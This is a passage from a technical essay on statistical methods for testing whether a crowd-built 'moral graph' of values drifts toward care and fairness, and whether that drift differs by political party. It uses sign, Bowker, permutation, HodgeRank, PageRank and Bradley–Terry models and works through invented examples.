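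The sign test assumes that each edge is equally likely to run in either direction. If the language model wrote 70% of the cross-group stories in the forward direction, and raters accepted stories regardless of direction, 18 or more forward edges would occur 39% of the time. The test also assumes that edges are independent, but edges in a moral graph are not independent.

### A table of all five foundations

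Researchers can find out which foundations account for an imbalance by labeling each card with its highest-scoring foundation and sorting the edges into a five-by-five table. The invented table below contains the same 24 cross-group edges and the graph's 16 within-group edges. Each edge runs from the foundation in its row to the foundation in its column.

| From | To care | To fairness | To loyalty | To authority | To purity |
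|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fairness | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Loyalty | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Authority | 8 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Purity | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In 1948 the statistician Albert Bowker proposed a test of whether such a table is symmetric, meaning that each pair of categories has as many cases in one direction as in the other. As *A measure of departure from symmetry via the Fisher-Rao distance* (2024) restates the hypothesis, a case that falls in either of two opposite cells has a one-half chance of falling in each. Bowker's test therefore works like a separate sign test for each pair of foundations, with the results added up:

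B = Σ (nᵢⱼ − nⱼᵢ)² / (nᵢⱼ + nⱼᵢ)

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of edges from foundation i to foundation j, and the sum covers each pair once. Naser-Khdour, Minh and colleagues used the test to check models of how DNA evolves in *The Prevalence and Impact of Model Violations in Phylogenetic Analysis* (2019). They compared B with a chi-squared distribution that has one degree of freedom for each pair with at least one case. The table has nine such pairs, because no edge joins authority and purity. B is 9.31, and p is 0.41.

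That result is far from significant, although the sign test gave a p-value of 0.023 for the same graph. The authority and care pair alone contributes 5.44 to the total. But Bowker's test measures asymmetry in every pair, including care and fairness, and the eight pairs with less asymmetry make the imbalance harder to detect.

The Stuart–Maxwell test uses only the margins of the table. For each foundation, it compares the number of edges that leave for other foundations with the number that arrive from them. Five edges leave care and 16 arrive, while 13 leave authority and 3 arrive. The test combines these differences, allowing for their correlations, and gives a statistic of 8.26 (p = 0.083). The test has four degrees of freedom because the five differences must add up to zero.

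Bowker's test can also detect a pattern that the Stuart–Maxwell test misses. Suppose six edges run from loyalty to care, six from care to authority, six from authority to loyalty, and none in reverse. Each foundation has as many outgoing edges as incoming ones, so the Stuart–Maxwell statistic is zero. Bowker's statistic is 18 on three degrees of freedom, with p below 0.001. The table is very asymmetric but shows no drift, since six cross-group edges run each way.

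Researchers should test for drift with the comparison they planned, forward against backward, and use the larger table to find out where any drift comes from. In the example, most of the drift comes from the edges between authority and care. Eight of these nine edges run forward (p = 0.039), compared with 10 of the other 15 (p = 0.30). But picking the most striking of six cross-group pairs gives researchers six chances to find a low p-value by chance. Multiplying the p-value by six, a simple correction for this, raises it to 0.23.

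### When the cells are nearly empty

The chi-squared approximation needs reasonably large counts in each cell, and most cells in this table have three edges or fewer. Only one edge joins loyalty and purity, and it adds (1 − 0)²/1 = 1 to Bowker's statistic whichever way it runs, so this pair adds a degree of freedom but no information. *Assessing adult physical activity and compliance with 2008 CDC guidelines* (2023) describes Bowker's test as sensitive to zero or low counts, and reports repeating it on a smaller table without the emptiest cells to see whether the result held.

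A better remedy is to calculate the p-value exactly or by simulation. For Bowker's test, a computer reverses each edge with probability one half, recalculates B, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of these random tables whose B is at least as large as the observed B.

This can change a p-value noticeably. *Exact tests to compare contingency tables under quasi-independence and quasi-symmetry* (2017) compares two square tables and reports an exact p of 0.029, compared with 0.014 from the usual approximation. For a sparse table of 39 observations, about the size of the invented graph, *Sequential Implementation of Monte Carlo Tests with Uniformly Bounded Resampling Risk* reports 0.031 from the approximation and 0.040 from simulation. Both examples test different hypotheses from Bowker's, but the approximation has the same weakness in Bowker's test.

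The result can also depend on the choice of statistic. *An introduction to how chi-square and classical exact tests often wildly misreport* (2012) compares several statistics on tables of self-reported health. In its examples, a root-mean-square statistic detected one kind of asymmetry better than the classical statistics did, but the classical statistics were much better at detecting another. Researchers should therefore choose the statistic before they see the table.

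### Nine edges, six values

Simulation corrects the approximation but still assumes that edges are independent. In an invented graph where three binding values each point to the same three individualizing values, all nine edges run forward, and the sign test gives p = 2/512 = 0.004.

Suppose raters find some of the six cards wiser than others for reasons unrelated to moral foundations, such as how vague or well written they are. If the three binding cards happen to be the three weakest, that single coincidence will make all nine edges run forward.

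A label permutation test measures how often randomly assigned labels would produce an imbalance this large. It keeps the edges fixed and covers all 20 ways to label three of the six values "binding" and the other three "individualizing". With the real labels, all nine edges run from one group to the other, and swapping the two labels reverses all nine. Under each of the other 18 labelings, four edges run one way between the groups, one runs the other way, and four fall within a group. Two of the 20 labelings, including the real one, are this lopsided, so p = 0.10.

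The strength of the evidence is limited by having only six values, so collecting more votes on the same nine pairs would not help, but adding one value to each side would. Four values on each side can be arranged in 70 ways, so if each binding value pointed to all four individualizing ones, p would fall to 2/70, or 0.029. The sign test on those 16 edges would give 0.00003.

On the same small graph, the sign test gives p below 0.05 if at least eight of the nine edges run the same way. If the edges were independent, this would happen by chance 3.9% of the time. But if raters rank the six values in an order unrelated to foundation, and every edge follows that ranking, it will happen in 4 out of 20 cases, so the false alarm rate is 20%.

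In larger networks the error can be much worse. *Permutation tests for Poisson network regression* (Dekker and Krause, 2026) simulated counts of interactions between people, some of whom were more active or popular than others. A standard test based on the normal distribution rejected a true null hypothesis up to 96% of the time.

Dependence can also make a test too cautious. *Testing Spatial Symmetry Using Contingency Tables Based on Nearest Neighbor Relations* (Ceyhan, 2014) considers points of different classes, such as plants of two species, each linked to its nearest neighbor. It tests whether links from the first class to the second are as common as links in the opposite direction, the same symmetry that the sign test is used to check in a moral graph. In this setting the test rejected symmetry far too rarely. A point is often the nearest neighbor of its own nearest neighbor, so many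 links come in opposite pairs, which add to the total number of links but not to the difference between the two directions. For a complete map of points, Ceyhan's remedy is to reassign the class labels at random.

False alarms are the greater danger in a moral graph because one popular card can receive many edges. Suppose a single care card receives 12 of the 18 forward edges in the graph with 24 edges. Without that card, six edges run forward and six run backward. Researchers should recalculate the drift with each card left out in turn and report the largest change.

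### Reshuffling labels in a full graph

A graph with 85 values has too many possible arrangements of labels to list, so a computer draws a random sample of them. For each one, it keeps every arrow in place, shuffles the labels among the binding and individualizing values, and recalculates the drift. *Statistical Inference in Political Networks Research* (2017) explains that this kind of shuffling preserves the network's structure, including its edges, and breaks only its relationship with the characteristic under study. A value with twelve incoming arrows still has twelve after every shuffle, but its label may change.

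The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a drift at least as large as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

where "large" ignores the sign. *Testing for Association in Multi-View Network Data* (2019) adds the two ones so that a simulated p-value is never exactly zero. With 1,000 shuffles, a true p of 0.04 has a standard error of about 0.006, so another run could easily land above 0.05. With 10,000 shuffles the standard error is about 0.002.

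Shuffling labels makes sense only among values that could have swapped places. In the 2023 trial, most of the purity cards probably came from the abortion question and few from the homework question. Researchers should therefore shuffle labels within each scenario, so that every shuffled graph has as many binding values in the abortion scenario as the real graph.

Closely related cards cause a similar problem. Even after the system merges duplicates, a graph might contain three slightly different cards about following one's faith. If one of them loses to a care card, the other two probably will too. According to *Network Dependence Can Lead to Spurious Associations and Invalid Inference* (2019), an association between an outcome and its supposed cause can be spurious when both are similar among neighbors in a network. Giving near-identical cards the same label in every shuffle would keep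 them from counting as separate pieces of evidence.

Researchers may also want to rule out a rival explanation, such as raters preferring longer cards when binding cards are shorter. They could use double semi-partialling, a method studied by Dekker and Krause. They would first use card length to predict which card in each pair is more individualizing. They would then shuffle only the part of the label difference that length does not predict, while keeping length in the model of the votes. Such adjusted tests are approximate. According to *Finite-sample Valid Permutation Inference under Multi-way Clustering* (2026), the classic network permutation tests do not give exact p-values for general regressions in small samples.

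### What each baseline holds fixed

A low p-value from label permutation means that a value's foundation is related to its position in the graph. But shuffling labels doesn't correct for the order in which the language model wrote the stories, so that order could explain the entire relationship.

Another baseline keeps every pair of values and reverses the arrows at random. For the count of forward edges, this is the sign test done by simulation. It is more useful for checking whether a graph has any order. De Bacco, Larremore and Moore (2017), in *A physical model for efficient ranking in networks*, measured how well the best possible ranking fit a network's arrows, then compared that with the fit for copies whose arrows they had reversed at random. They found a clear hierarchy in university hiring networks and two groups of parakeets (p < 0.0001) but not in a network of Asian elephants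 (p > 0.4), even though another method could put the elephants in an appealing order that only a few arrows contradicted. A moral graph could likewise seem to show a neat progression toward wisdom when its arrows fit a ranking not clearly better than randomly reversed ones would.

Random reversal can't show whether an order has anything to do with moral foundations. The graph of nine edges has a p-value of 0.004 under reversal because its order is very clear, but that order may still match the foundations only by coincidence.

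To isolate the raters' effect, researchers have to hold fixed the pairs the model offered and the order in which it wrote each story, so that only the raters' decisions to accept or reject vary. Suppose the model wrote 40 stories, 28 forward and 12 backward, and the 24 cross-group edges came from raters accepting 18 of the forward stories (64%) and 6 of the backward ones (50%). If direction made no difference, the 24 acceptances would be a random draw from the 40 stories, and about 17 of them would be forward, since 24 × 28/40 = 16.8. Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability of each possible draw, gives p = 0.49. The 18 out of 24 that looked significant before therefore looks like what the model's stories would produce if raters ignored direction.

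Biologists use a similar baseline for social networks. An example in *A guide to choosing and implementing reference models for social network analysis* (2020) tests whether individuals are friendlier to others with the same nose color. Individuals can be friendly only to those they meet, so the analysis swaps who starts each friendly interaction only within subgroups. Otherwise, the pattern of who meets whom could look like a preference. The same problem could arise in a moral graph, because a language model selects which values are paired.

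Fisher's test, like the sign test, assumes independent observations, but the 40 stories still share cards. Researchers could repeatedly shuffle the foundation labels among the cards and recalculate the gap between the two acceptance rates each time. This method is also only approximate when the model's choice of order depends on the cards' foundations.

An experiment can provide a better test if researchers write stories in both orders, randomly choose which version each rater sees, and then repeat the random assignment on a computer. *Finite-sample Valid Permutation Inference under Multi-way Clustering* explains that such a test is exact for a "sharp" hypothesis, in this case that every rater would have given the same answer to either version. Rejecting that hypothesis would show that direction mattered for these particular cards. How well the result generalizes to care and authority still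 depends on the number of different cards, and label permutation remains the better way to check that.

### Why surviving edges are not enough

In the example with 40 stories, the finished graph omits the 16 stories that raters rejected. Without them, a reader can't tell whether the 18 forward edges came from 20 forward stories or from 200.

Acceptance rules also exaggerate small preferences. Suppose the model writes equal numbers of stories in each direction and 15 raters judge each story, each with a 55% chance of saying yes to a forward story and a 45% chance of saying yes to a backward one. A majority will accept 65% of the forward stories and 35% of the backward ones, so 65% of the surviving edges run forward. If the rule instead required 10 yes votes out of 15, 77% of the surviving edges would run forward, even with the same raters.

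The 2023 trial had already filtered out pairs with too few votes. Raters saw stories close to their own values, so pairs of popular values were more likely to become candidates. If care values were more popular than purity values, for example, the candidates would overrepresent pairs that include care values. A fair test needs every story the model wrote, with its direction and all of its votes.

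### From counts to scores

Counting cross-group edges leaves out every edge that touches an unlabeled value. In an invented graph with six separate parts, each part has an authority value that points to an unlabeled curiosity value, which points to a care value. There are no cross-group edges to count, yet care is two steps above authority in all six parts. If labels were random, the probability of all six parts having the same order would be 2/64, or 0.031. Scoring every value reveals this pattern.

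Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, proposed a method of scoring now called HodgeRank. It finds the scores s that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ wᵢⱼ (sⱼ − sᵢ − yᵢⱼ)²

In a moral graph, wᵢⱼ would be the number of raters who judged values i and j, and yᵢⱼ would measure how strongly they favored j over i, from −1 to 1. If raters judged stories in both orders, yᵢⱼ could be the yes rate for the move from i to j minus the yes rate for the move from j to i. The difference between the two values' scores should match yᵢⱼ as closely as possible across all pairs.

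No set of scores can reproduce a cycle. If A loses to B, B loses to C and C loses to A, all by the same margin, the best-fitting scores are all zero and the margins are left unexplained. Jiang and colleagues use the size of this leftover to judge how far to trust the ranking. They also split it into a local part, from triangles, and a global part, from longer loops. In their example, diners might disagree about the order of hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and about the order of caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first. Similarly, a moral graph with a large local leftover could still show a reliable gap between binding and individualizing values, but a large global leftover would cast doubt on that gap.

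A small leftover can remain even without cycles. If A loses to B, B loses to C and A loses to C, and each arrow counts as one full step, the best scores are −2/3, 0 and 2/3. These scores leave one-ninth of the total unexplained because the arrow from A to C should count for more than one step. Vote shares therefore work better than arrows that all count equally.

Applying HodgeRank to whole foundations gives the same statistics as the tests on the five-by-five table. Let w be the number of edges between two foundations, and y the difference between the counts in the two directions divided by w. The total to explain is then Bowker's statistic, 9.31, and the part explained by the scores is the Stuart–Maxwell statistic, 8.26. The remaining 1.05, which Naser-Khdour and colleagues use as a separate test of "internal symmetry", is small, so cycles account for little of the imbalance in this table.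 Care scores 0.37, fairness 0.09, loyalty 0.04, purity −0.11 and authority −0.39, which puts loyalty close to fairness.

De Bacco and colleagues' method, SpringRank, treats each arrow as a spring. In a moral graph, the wiser value would rest one step above the other, and the springs would stretch or compress until their total energy was as low as possible:

energy = ½ Σ (s_head − s_tail − 1)²

where the sum covers every arrow. In this basic form the scores are identical to HodgeRank's when each arrow counts as one full step. SpringRank also comes with the test of hierarchy that the elephants failed, and with an optional weak spring that pulls every value toward zero. The extra spring matters if the graph is in several disconnected pieces. Without it, a score in one piece has no fixed relationship to a score in another.

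SpringRank's underlying model also assumes that two items are more likely to interact if they have similar ranks, which is reasonable for sports teams or universities. In a moral graph, the language model picks the pairs, so the fact that two values were paired is evidence more about the language model than about the values' wisdom. De Bacco and colleagues say that methods which predict only an arrow's direction, and not its existence, suit experiments where the experimenter chooses the pairs. Models of single votes can predict direction alone.

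Once each value has a score, researchers can subtract the average score of the binding values from that of the individualizing values, then reshuffle the labels to get a p-value. If the graph is in pieces, they should compare and shuffle within each piece. Dekker and Krause greatly improved their tests by modeling how strongly each person tends to send and receive messages. Researchers can't apply this remedy directly to a moral graph, because a foundation is a fixed property of a value, so a model that gave every value its own effect would leave nothing for the foundation to explain. Scoring the values first avoids this problem.

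Unlike direct counts, scores assume that raters' judgments are transitive, meaning that if raters approve two consecutive steps, they would also approve moving directly from the first value to the last. In the six-part graph, nobody judged authority against care, so the conclusion that raters would find care wiser depends on this assumption. Klingefjord and colleagues make the same assumption when they use PageRank. They say it seems to hold for at least one step but needs more research. Researchers could test it by writing stories for some of the pairs that are connected only indirectly.

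### Drift among the winning values

A developer would mostly train on the winning values, which come from PageRank and not from average scores. De Bacco and colleagues point out that PageRank by design ranks a few important items highly and reveals little about the rest. PageRank can therefore hide a drift or create one.

In PageRank's usual form, every value gets the same base score and passes on 85% of its own score, divided equally among its outgoing arrows. Take an invented context in which five binding values point to one care value, and the care value points to an authority value. Five of the six arrows run forward, a strong drift. With a base score of 1, the scores are

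care value: 1 + 0.85 × 5 = 5.25

authority value: 1 + 0.85 × 5.25 ≈ 5.46

The authority value wins with a single incoming arrow because that arrow comes from the care value, which has arrows from all the other values. A model trained on the winner would show no sign of the drift toward care. HodgeRank also puts the authority value first, but its group averages still show the drift, since the care value scores one step above the bottom and the six binding values average a third of a step.

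The result also depends on what share of their scores values pass on. If the share is 75% instead of 85%, the care value wins by 4.75 to 4.56. The two values tie at 80%. Anyone who reports a drift among winners should show how it changes with this share.

Conversely, every winner can be an individualizing value even when the drift is zero. This happens if, in every context, two care values point to an authority value, which points to a fairness value, and a loyalty value points to the same fairness value. Two arrows run forward and two run backward, so the drift is zero. The authority value scores 1 + 0.85 × 2 = 2.7, and the fairness value wins with 1 + 0.85 × 2.7 + 0.85 ≈ 4.15.

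Researchers can also test the winning values by reshuffling labels, but they have to count each value only once. Suppose a graph has 30 binding and 30 individualizing values, and individualizing values win in 8 of 10 contexts. If ten different values won, p is 0.08. If only five values won, each in two contexts, four of the five are individualizing and p is 0.35.

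## Letting the direction depend on the rater's ideology

None of these tests can show whether the two parties agree, because an edge combines everyone's votes. In an invented example, 80% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans say that the person in an upgrade story became wiser, and each party casts half the votes. The pooled rate is 65%, so a majority rule produces an edge even though Republicans are evenly split. The same edge would appear if 65% of each party said yes, or if 95% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans did.

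The Meaning Alignment Institute nevertheless calls its graph "a bridging result, but without any bridging math". Bridging systems favor statements that win support from groups that usually disagree. The Institute did not favor edges that both parties supported, and its limit on opposed votes would not rule out an edge that left one party merely unconvinced.

To detect differences by party, researchers need a model fitted to every individual vote across many stories, because splitting each edge's votes by party leaves too few to compare. With 15 votes on a story, each party has seven or eight, and the gap between 80% and 50% would have a standard error of about 23 percentage points. One story therefore provides almost no evidence about party differences.

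### From two scores to a vote

The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized in 1952. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, describe its use in sports, voting and the training of language models. Each item has a score s, and

chance of preferring j to i = exp(sⱼ) / [exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ)]

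An item one point ahead wins 73% of the time. The formula is simpler in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of winning. A chance of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 80% has log-odds of 1.39. The log-odds of preferring j to i are sⱼ − sᵢ.

The model depends only on differences between scores, so it can't show how much anyone likes either item. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, notes that two people can give identical answers even if one likes every item and the other dislikes them all. So care can score higher than authority even among raters who think highly of both.

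Raters of a moral graph say yes or no to a story that moves from value i to value j, so the model also needs the term *a*, their general readiness to say yes:

log-odds of yes = a + sⱼ − sᵢ

Here *a* is in log-odds instead of percentage points. Sports statisticians add a similar term for home advantage.

The next step is to let the scores depend on the foundation labels. Let x be 1 for an individualizing value and 0 for a binding one, leaving aside values in neither group, which would need a coefficient of their own. Then

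sᵢ = βxᵢ + vᵢ

The coefficient β is the amount added to a value's score if it rests on care or fairness, and vᵢ is the appeal that card i has for any other reason. A story that moves from a binding value to an individualizing one gains β, and a story that moves the other way loses it. The statistical package *BradleyTerry2* includes a term like vᵢ because two players with the same characteristics can still differ in ability, just as two care cards can differ in appeal.

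### Adding the rater

If the model adds the same term for a rater's politics to both scores, the term cancels out when the model subtracts one score from the other. Cattelan makes this point about raters' ages. A rater's trait can affect the comparison only if it changes one item's score more than the other's, which statisticians call an interaction.

Cattelan's main example is a survey of 303 students in Vienna, who compared six European universities as places to spend a semester. Knowing French made students more likely to choose Paris. Cattelan's estimates imply that a management student with good English has a 41% chance of choosing Paris over London if they also have good French, and about a 19% chance if they don't. Similarly, being a Republican might raise the score of authority values relative to care values.

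Let z be −½ for a Democrat and +½ for a Republican, with independents at 0 or in a category of their own. The full model for rater r and story t is

log-odds of yes = a + γzᵣ + gᵣ + wₜ + sⱼᵣ − sᵢᵣ

sᵢᵣ = (β + δzᵣ + hᵣ)xᵢ + vᵢ + cᵢzᵣ

where the score of a value now depends on who is judging it.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | Readiness to say yes, midway between the parties |
| γ | How much readier Republicans are than Democrats to say yes to any story |
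| β | Direction toward care and fairness, midway between the parties |
| δ | How much stronger that direction is among Republicans (negative if it is stronger among Democrats) |
| gᵣ | One rater's own readiness to say yes |
| hᵣ | One rater's own direction |
| vᵢ | One card's appeal for reasons other than its foundation |
| cᵢ | One card's extra appeal to Republicans for reasons other than its foundation |
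| wₜ | How persuasive one story is |

The most important coefficient here is δ. Although the term γzᵣ depends only on the rater, it doesn't cancel out, because it affects how readily the rater says yes rather than the scores.

### Reading the coefficients as probabilities

The invented story that 80% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans approve could belong to two very different patterns. Suppose it runs forward (from binding to individualizing) and that raters also judge a matching backward story. For a typical rater, card and story, with all the random terms at zero, the model gives:

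| Pattern | Democrats, forward | Democrats, backward | Republicans, forward | Republicans, backward | a | γ | β | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only Democrats favor a direction | 80% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.35 | −0.69 | 0.35 | −0.69 |
| Both favor it equally | 80% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 0 | −1.39 | 0.69 | 0 |

In the first pattern, *a* means that someone midway between the parties would approve 59% of stories that stay within one group. The negative γ means that Democrats would approve 67% of those stories and Republicans 50%. With β, the person in the middle would approve 67% of forward stories and 50% of backward ones. Adding δ means that all of this difference comes from Democrats.

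In the second pattern, Republicans are harder to convince of anything, but they prefer forward stories to backward ones as strongly as Democrats do. The forward stories alone would show a 30-point party gap in both patterns. If the language model wrote no backward stories, researchers could estimate each party's readiness from stories within a group, but they would have to assume that those stories were equally persuasive.

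A coefficient in log-odds doesn't correspond to a fixed number of percentage points. Adding 0.69 raises a 50% chance to 67%, but an 80% chance only to 89%. The choice of scale can even change which party shows the larger effect. Suppose Democrats approve 95% of forward stories and 85% of backward ones, while Republicans approve 70% and 50%. Half the difference is 5 points for Democrats and 10 for Republicans, yet in log-odds the direction is 0.60 for Democrats and 0.42 for Republicans. Researchers should publish the four predicted rates along with δ, and be wary of a party gap that appears on only one scale.

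Those predicted rates should also be averages over the raters and stories. If the random terms together have a standard deviation of 1, a forward story with an 80% chance of approval from a typical rater will have about a 76% chance on average, because an 80% chance has more room to fall than to rise.

The analyst must also decide how to count "not sure" answers. Suppose that out of 100 Democrats, 60 say yes, 30 say no and 10 are unsure, while out of 100 Republicans, 40 say yes, 20 say no and 40 are unsure. Dropping the unsure answers gives both groups a 67% yes rate, but counting them as not saying yes produces a 20-point gap. Cattelan describes models that keep all the answers by treating "no preference" as a middle step between the two choices. This middle category can be large for moral questions. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had people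 compare pairs of chatbots, and 65% of judgments about trust, ethics and safety were ties, compared with 10% of judgments about the overall winner.

### What the random effects protect against

Each rater in the 2023 trial cast up to three votes, and each card appeared in several stories. The terms gᵣ, hᵣ, vᵢ, cᵢ and wₜ are random effects, so the model estimates how much raters, cards and stories vary and treats the ones in the study as a sample. For example, if gᵣ has a standard deviation of 1, about two-thirds of raters facing an evenly balanced story have a 27% to 73% chance of saying yes.

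Omitting these terms can make differences between groups look far more certain than they are. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalyzed about 13,000 ratings by 262 people of how offensive Reddit comments were. An earlier analysis had allowed for differences between comments but not between raters, and had found many significant effects of age and race. When Maurer and colleagues gave each rater their own baseline, none of these effects remained significant. The estimates hardly changed, but they became less certain. Raters aged 30 to 34 still scored comments 0.28 points lower than the reference group, but the standard error rose from 0.04 to 0.15.

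Such a large correction is unlikely in a moral graph, where each person votes three times instead of about 50. If two votes by the same rater have a correlation of ρ, the variance of a group average grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of votes per person. The change that Maurer and colleagues found implies a ρ of roughly 0.24. With three votes per person, the same correlation would raise the standard error by about 22%.

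The number of cards is probably a greater danger. Suppose two popular care cards contain phrases that Democrats like and Republicans distrust. Hundreds of votes on those cards could make the parties appear to disagree about care. The term cᵢ gives each card its own party gap, so the model will attribute a gap to care only if it appears across many care cards. Label permutation applies the same caution to edges.

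Maurer and colleagues left out terms like hᵣ and cᵢ, which let an effect vary from rater to rater or item to item. They had no strong theoretical reason to include them, and the computation wasn't feasible with hundreds of predictors. A moral graph study, by contrast, has only a few predictors, and its central question is whether a direction varies between people.

Three votes are too few to learn one person's direction. In simulations from *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), where each artificial rater had fixed weights on the moral foundations, even 20 comparisons per rater could be too few for an ordinary estimate. If a rater's choices all fit one pattern perfectly, the estimated weights grow without limit, so the researchers had to pull them toward zero. Random effects similarly pull each rater's estimate toward the average.

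Petrova and colleagues show that such a model can work on a large scale. They gave each of 28 chatbots an overall score plus adjustments for the age, ethnicity and politics of the 23,404 participants, and pulled poorly supported adjustments toward zero. A chatbot's rank within a political group differed from its overall rank by 1.5 places on average, compared with 2.8 places for age groups. But Fang and colleagues say that much of the statistical theory for models with rater effects is still missing, so before collecting votes, researchers should simulate a study with a known δ and check that the model recovers it.

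The model can also account for how the cards are worded. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of a French site where people compare chatbots, included in its model the differences between two answers in features such as formatting. Researchers could similarly include the difference in length or warmth between two cards. If δ then shrank toward zero, Democrats might be responding to warm wording rather than to care itself. The French analysis warns against reading a chatbot's remaining score as pure skill. The same caution applies to the remaining β, which would still include the effects of any unmeasured features.

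### When the parties judge different stories

In the examples so far, Republicans and Democrats judge the same stories. In the 2023 trial, they probably didn't, because the system matched stories to each rater's own value and, according to the Institute, Republicans and Democrats produced slightly different values.

This can create a party gap or hide one. The table below gives two invented cases, each with 100 votes from each party on two forward stories.

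| Case | Story A, Democrats | Story A, Republicans | Story B, Democrats | Story B, Republicans | Total, Democrats | Total, Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gap appears | 64 of 80 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 72% | 48% |
| A gap disappears | 18 of 20 (90%) | 49 of 70 (70%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 9 of 30 (30%) | 58% | 58% |

In the first case, the parties agree exactly about each story, but Democrats mostly saw the more convincing one, so the totals differ by 24 points. In the second, Democrats approve each story 20 points more often than Republicans, but the totals are equal because Republicans mostly saw the more convincing story.

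The random effect wₜ doesn't fully correct this. It allows stories to differ in persuasiveness, but it assumes that the persuasive ones are no more likely to reach one party than the other. Fang and colleagues point out that most uses of the Bradley–Terry model make a related assumption, that the choice of which items to compare is unrelated to how strong they are.

Matching stories to people's own values creates another problem. A Republican whose card is about faith and a Democrat whose card is about compassion may both see a story about someone moving from faith to compassion. The person in the story abandons the Republican's value and adopts the Democrat's. If everyone approves 70% of moves toward their own value and 50% of moves away from it, the parties' approval rates will differ by up to 20 points even though members of both are equally attached to the values they wrote. Adding a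 term for whether the story starts or ends with the rater's own value could adjust for this. But holding a faith value may be part of what makes someone a conservative, so the term could also remove some of the difference that δ should measure.

### Three ways to make the comparison fair

The best remedy is to assign stories to raters at random. Researchers would draw stories from a common pool and give each one to equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, regardless of which card the raters wrote or which scenario they preferred. With 85 values in the pool, few raters would get a story about their own value.

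The drawback is that people would judge values further from their concerns, though there is some evidence that they can. Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants cards written for all three scenarios and asked which would be wise to apply in the scenario they had chosen. Participants picked cards from other scenarios about as often as cards from their own (38.3% and 38.2% of the times they saw them). But the system had again favored cards close to each participant's value, so people might be less comfortable judging a truly random selection. A study could give each rater two random stories and one matched story, then use only the random ones to estimate δ.

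With existing data, researchers can compare Republicans and Democrats who judged the same story, giving each story its own fixed intercept to remove everything about it that affects all raters alike. They can then still estimate δ but not β, because a story's direction is the same for everyone who reads it. Stories judged by only one party add nothing to the estimate of δ, and those judged mostly by one party add little. If m Democrats and n Republicans judge a story, the information it provides about the party gap is roughly proportional to mn/(m + n), which is 3.5 for seven of each but only 0.9 for thirteen and one.

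Comparing Democrats and Republicans who read the same story can still understate the party gap when the system chose those readers. The Republicans who see a story about comforting a child are the ones who wrote a card about something similar, so they may resemble the story's Democratic readers more than they resemble other Republicans.

Weighting gives more influence to votes from people who were unlikely to see a story. In the first case in the table, a Democrat had an 80% chance of getting story A and a 20% chance of getting story B, so each Democratic vote on B would count four times as much as one on A. Both parties' weighted rates would then be 60%, which removes the false gap. In the second case, the weighted rates would be 70% and 50%, which reveals a real gap. Weighting also makes estimates less precise. The 100 Democratic votes in the first case would give about as much precision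 as 64 equally weighted votes.

Weighting works only if every participant had some chance of seeing every story. The trial's system picked the three closest stories, so a participant far from a story had no chance of seeing it, and no weight can replace the missing votes. A system that picked stories at random, with closer ones more likely, would avoid this if it stored the probability of each pick.

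Petrova and colleagues used weights for a different purpose, to make their participants match the British and American populations. Those weights don't correct for differences in what each group was shown, which could have arisen in their study too because an algorithm chose pairs of chatbots separately for each demographic group.

### Party, self-placement or moral priorities

Party affiliation is the most natural measure of ideology if the worry is that one side has prevailed. The 2023 trial already recruited by political affiliation, and results by party are easy to explain to the public. But party affiliation doesn't distinguish lukewarm Republicans from committed ones, and the categories differ between countries. Petrova and colleagues sorted Americans into Democrats, Republicans and independents, but needed five different parties for Britain.

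Asking people to place themselves on a scale from very liberal to very conservative captures more of the variation than party does, including among independents. If z runs from −½ at the liberal end to +½ at the conservative end, δ is the difference between the two extremes. This will usually be larger than the difference between the parties, so it can't be compared directly with a δ based on party.

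Kivikangas and colleagues found that the link between moral foundations and ideology varies with how a survey labels the political scale. The word "conservative" on its own can refer to economic or social views.

Separate questions about social and economic issues would reduce that ambiguity. Since social conservatism is more closely tied to the binding foundations, the social scale should have the larger δ. An economic δ of the same size would be surprising and might suggest that raters were following party loyalty. But the two scales are often strongly correlated. If the correlation is 0.7, entering both in the model makes each δ's standard error about 40% larger than if the scales were uncorrelated, so a small study may not be able to separate the two effects.

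Researchers could also measure each rater's moral foundations and use the gap between their scores for care and fairness and their scores for the binding foundations. This would probably predict votes best, but it comes close to asking the same question twice. Someone who says on a questionnaire that compassion matters more than obedience will tend to approve of a character who reaches the same conclusion. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* acknowledges a similar circularity in its simulation, where the choice of a uniform group "largely follows by construction" from the weights the researchers gave it.

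The foundation scores are more useful in a second model, alongside party. If the party δ falls to around zero once the model includes them, the parties still differ, but because their members have different moral priorities. If it stays large, something else about party explains the difference, such as raters recognizing which answer their own side would give.

A reasonable plan would use party as the main measure and the social scale as the second, and announce this before anyone sees the votes. Participants should answer all the political and moral questions before they talk to the chatbot, since the interview could change their answers.

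### What controlling for religion or education would ask

If the model includes religion, education and age so that δ shows the effect of ideology alone, it can hide a gap between the parties. In an invented example, religious raters in both parties approve 45% of forward stories and secular raters in both approve 75%. If 70% of Republicans and 30% of Democrats are religious, Republicans approve 54% overall and Democrats approve 66%. This 12-point gap disappears when the model compares people of the same religiosity.

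Both figures are correct. The 12-point gap means that a crowd with more Republicans would have approved fewer of these stories, and the gap of zero means that party makes no difference between two equally religious people. Someone deciding whether a moral graph represents the country fairly needs the first figure, because the Republicans who would have to live with the resulting chatbot are, on average, more religious, and they would be outvoted even if the reason is their religion and not their party.

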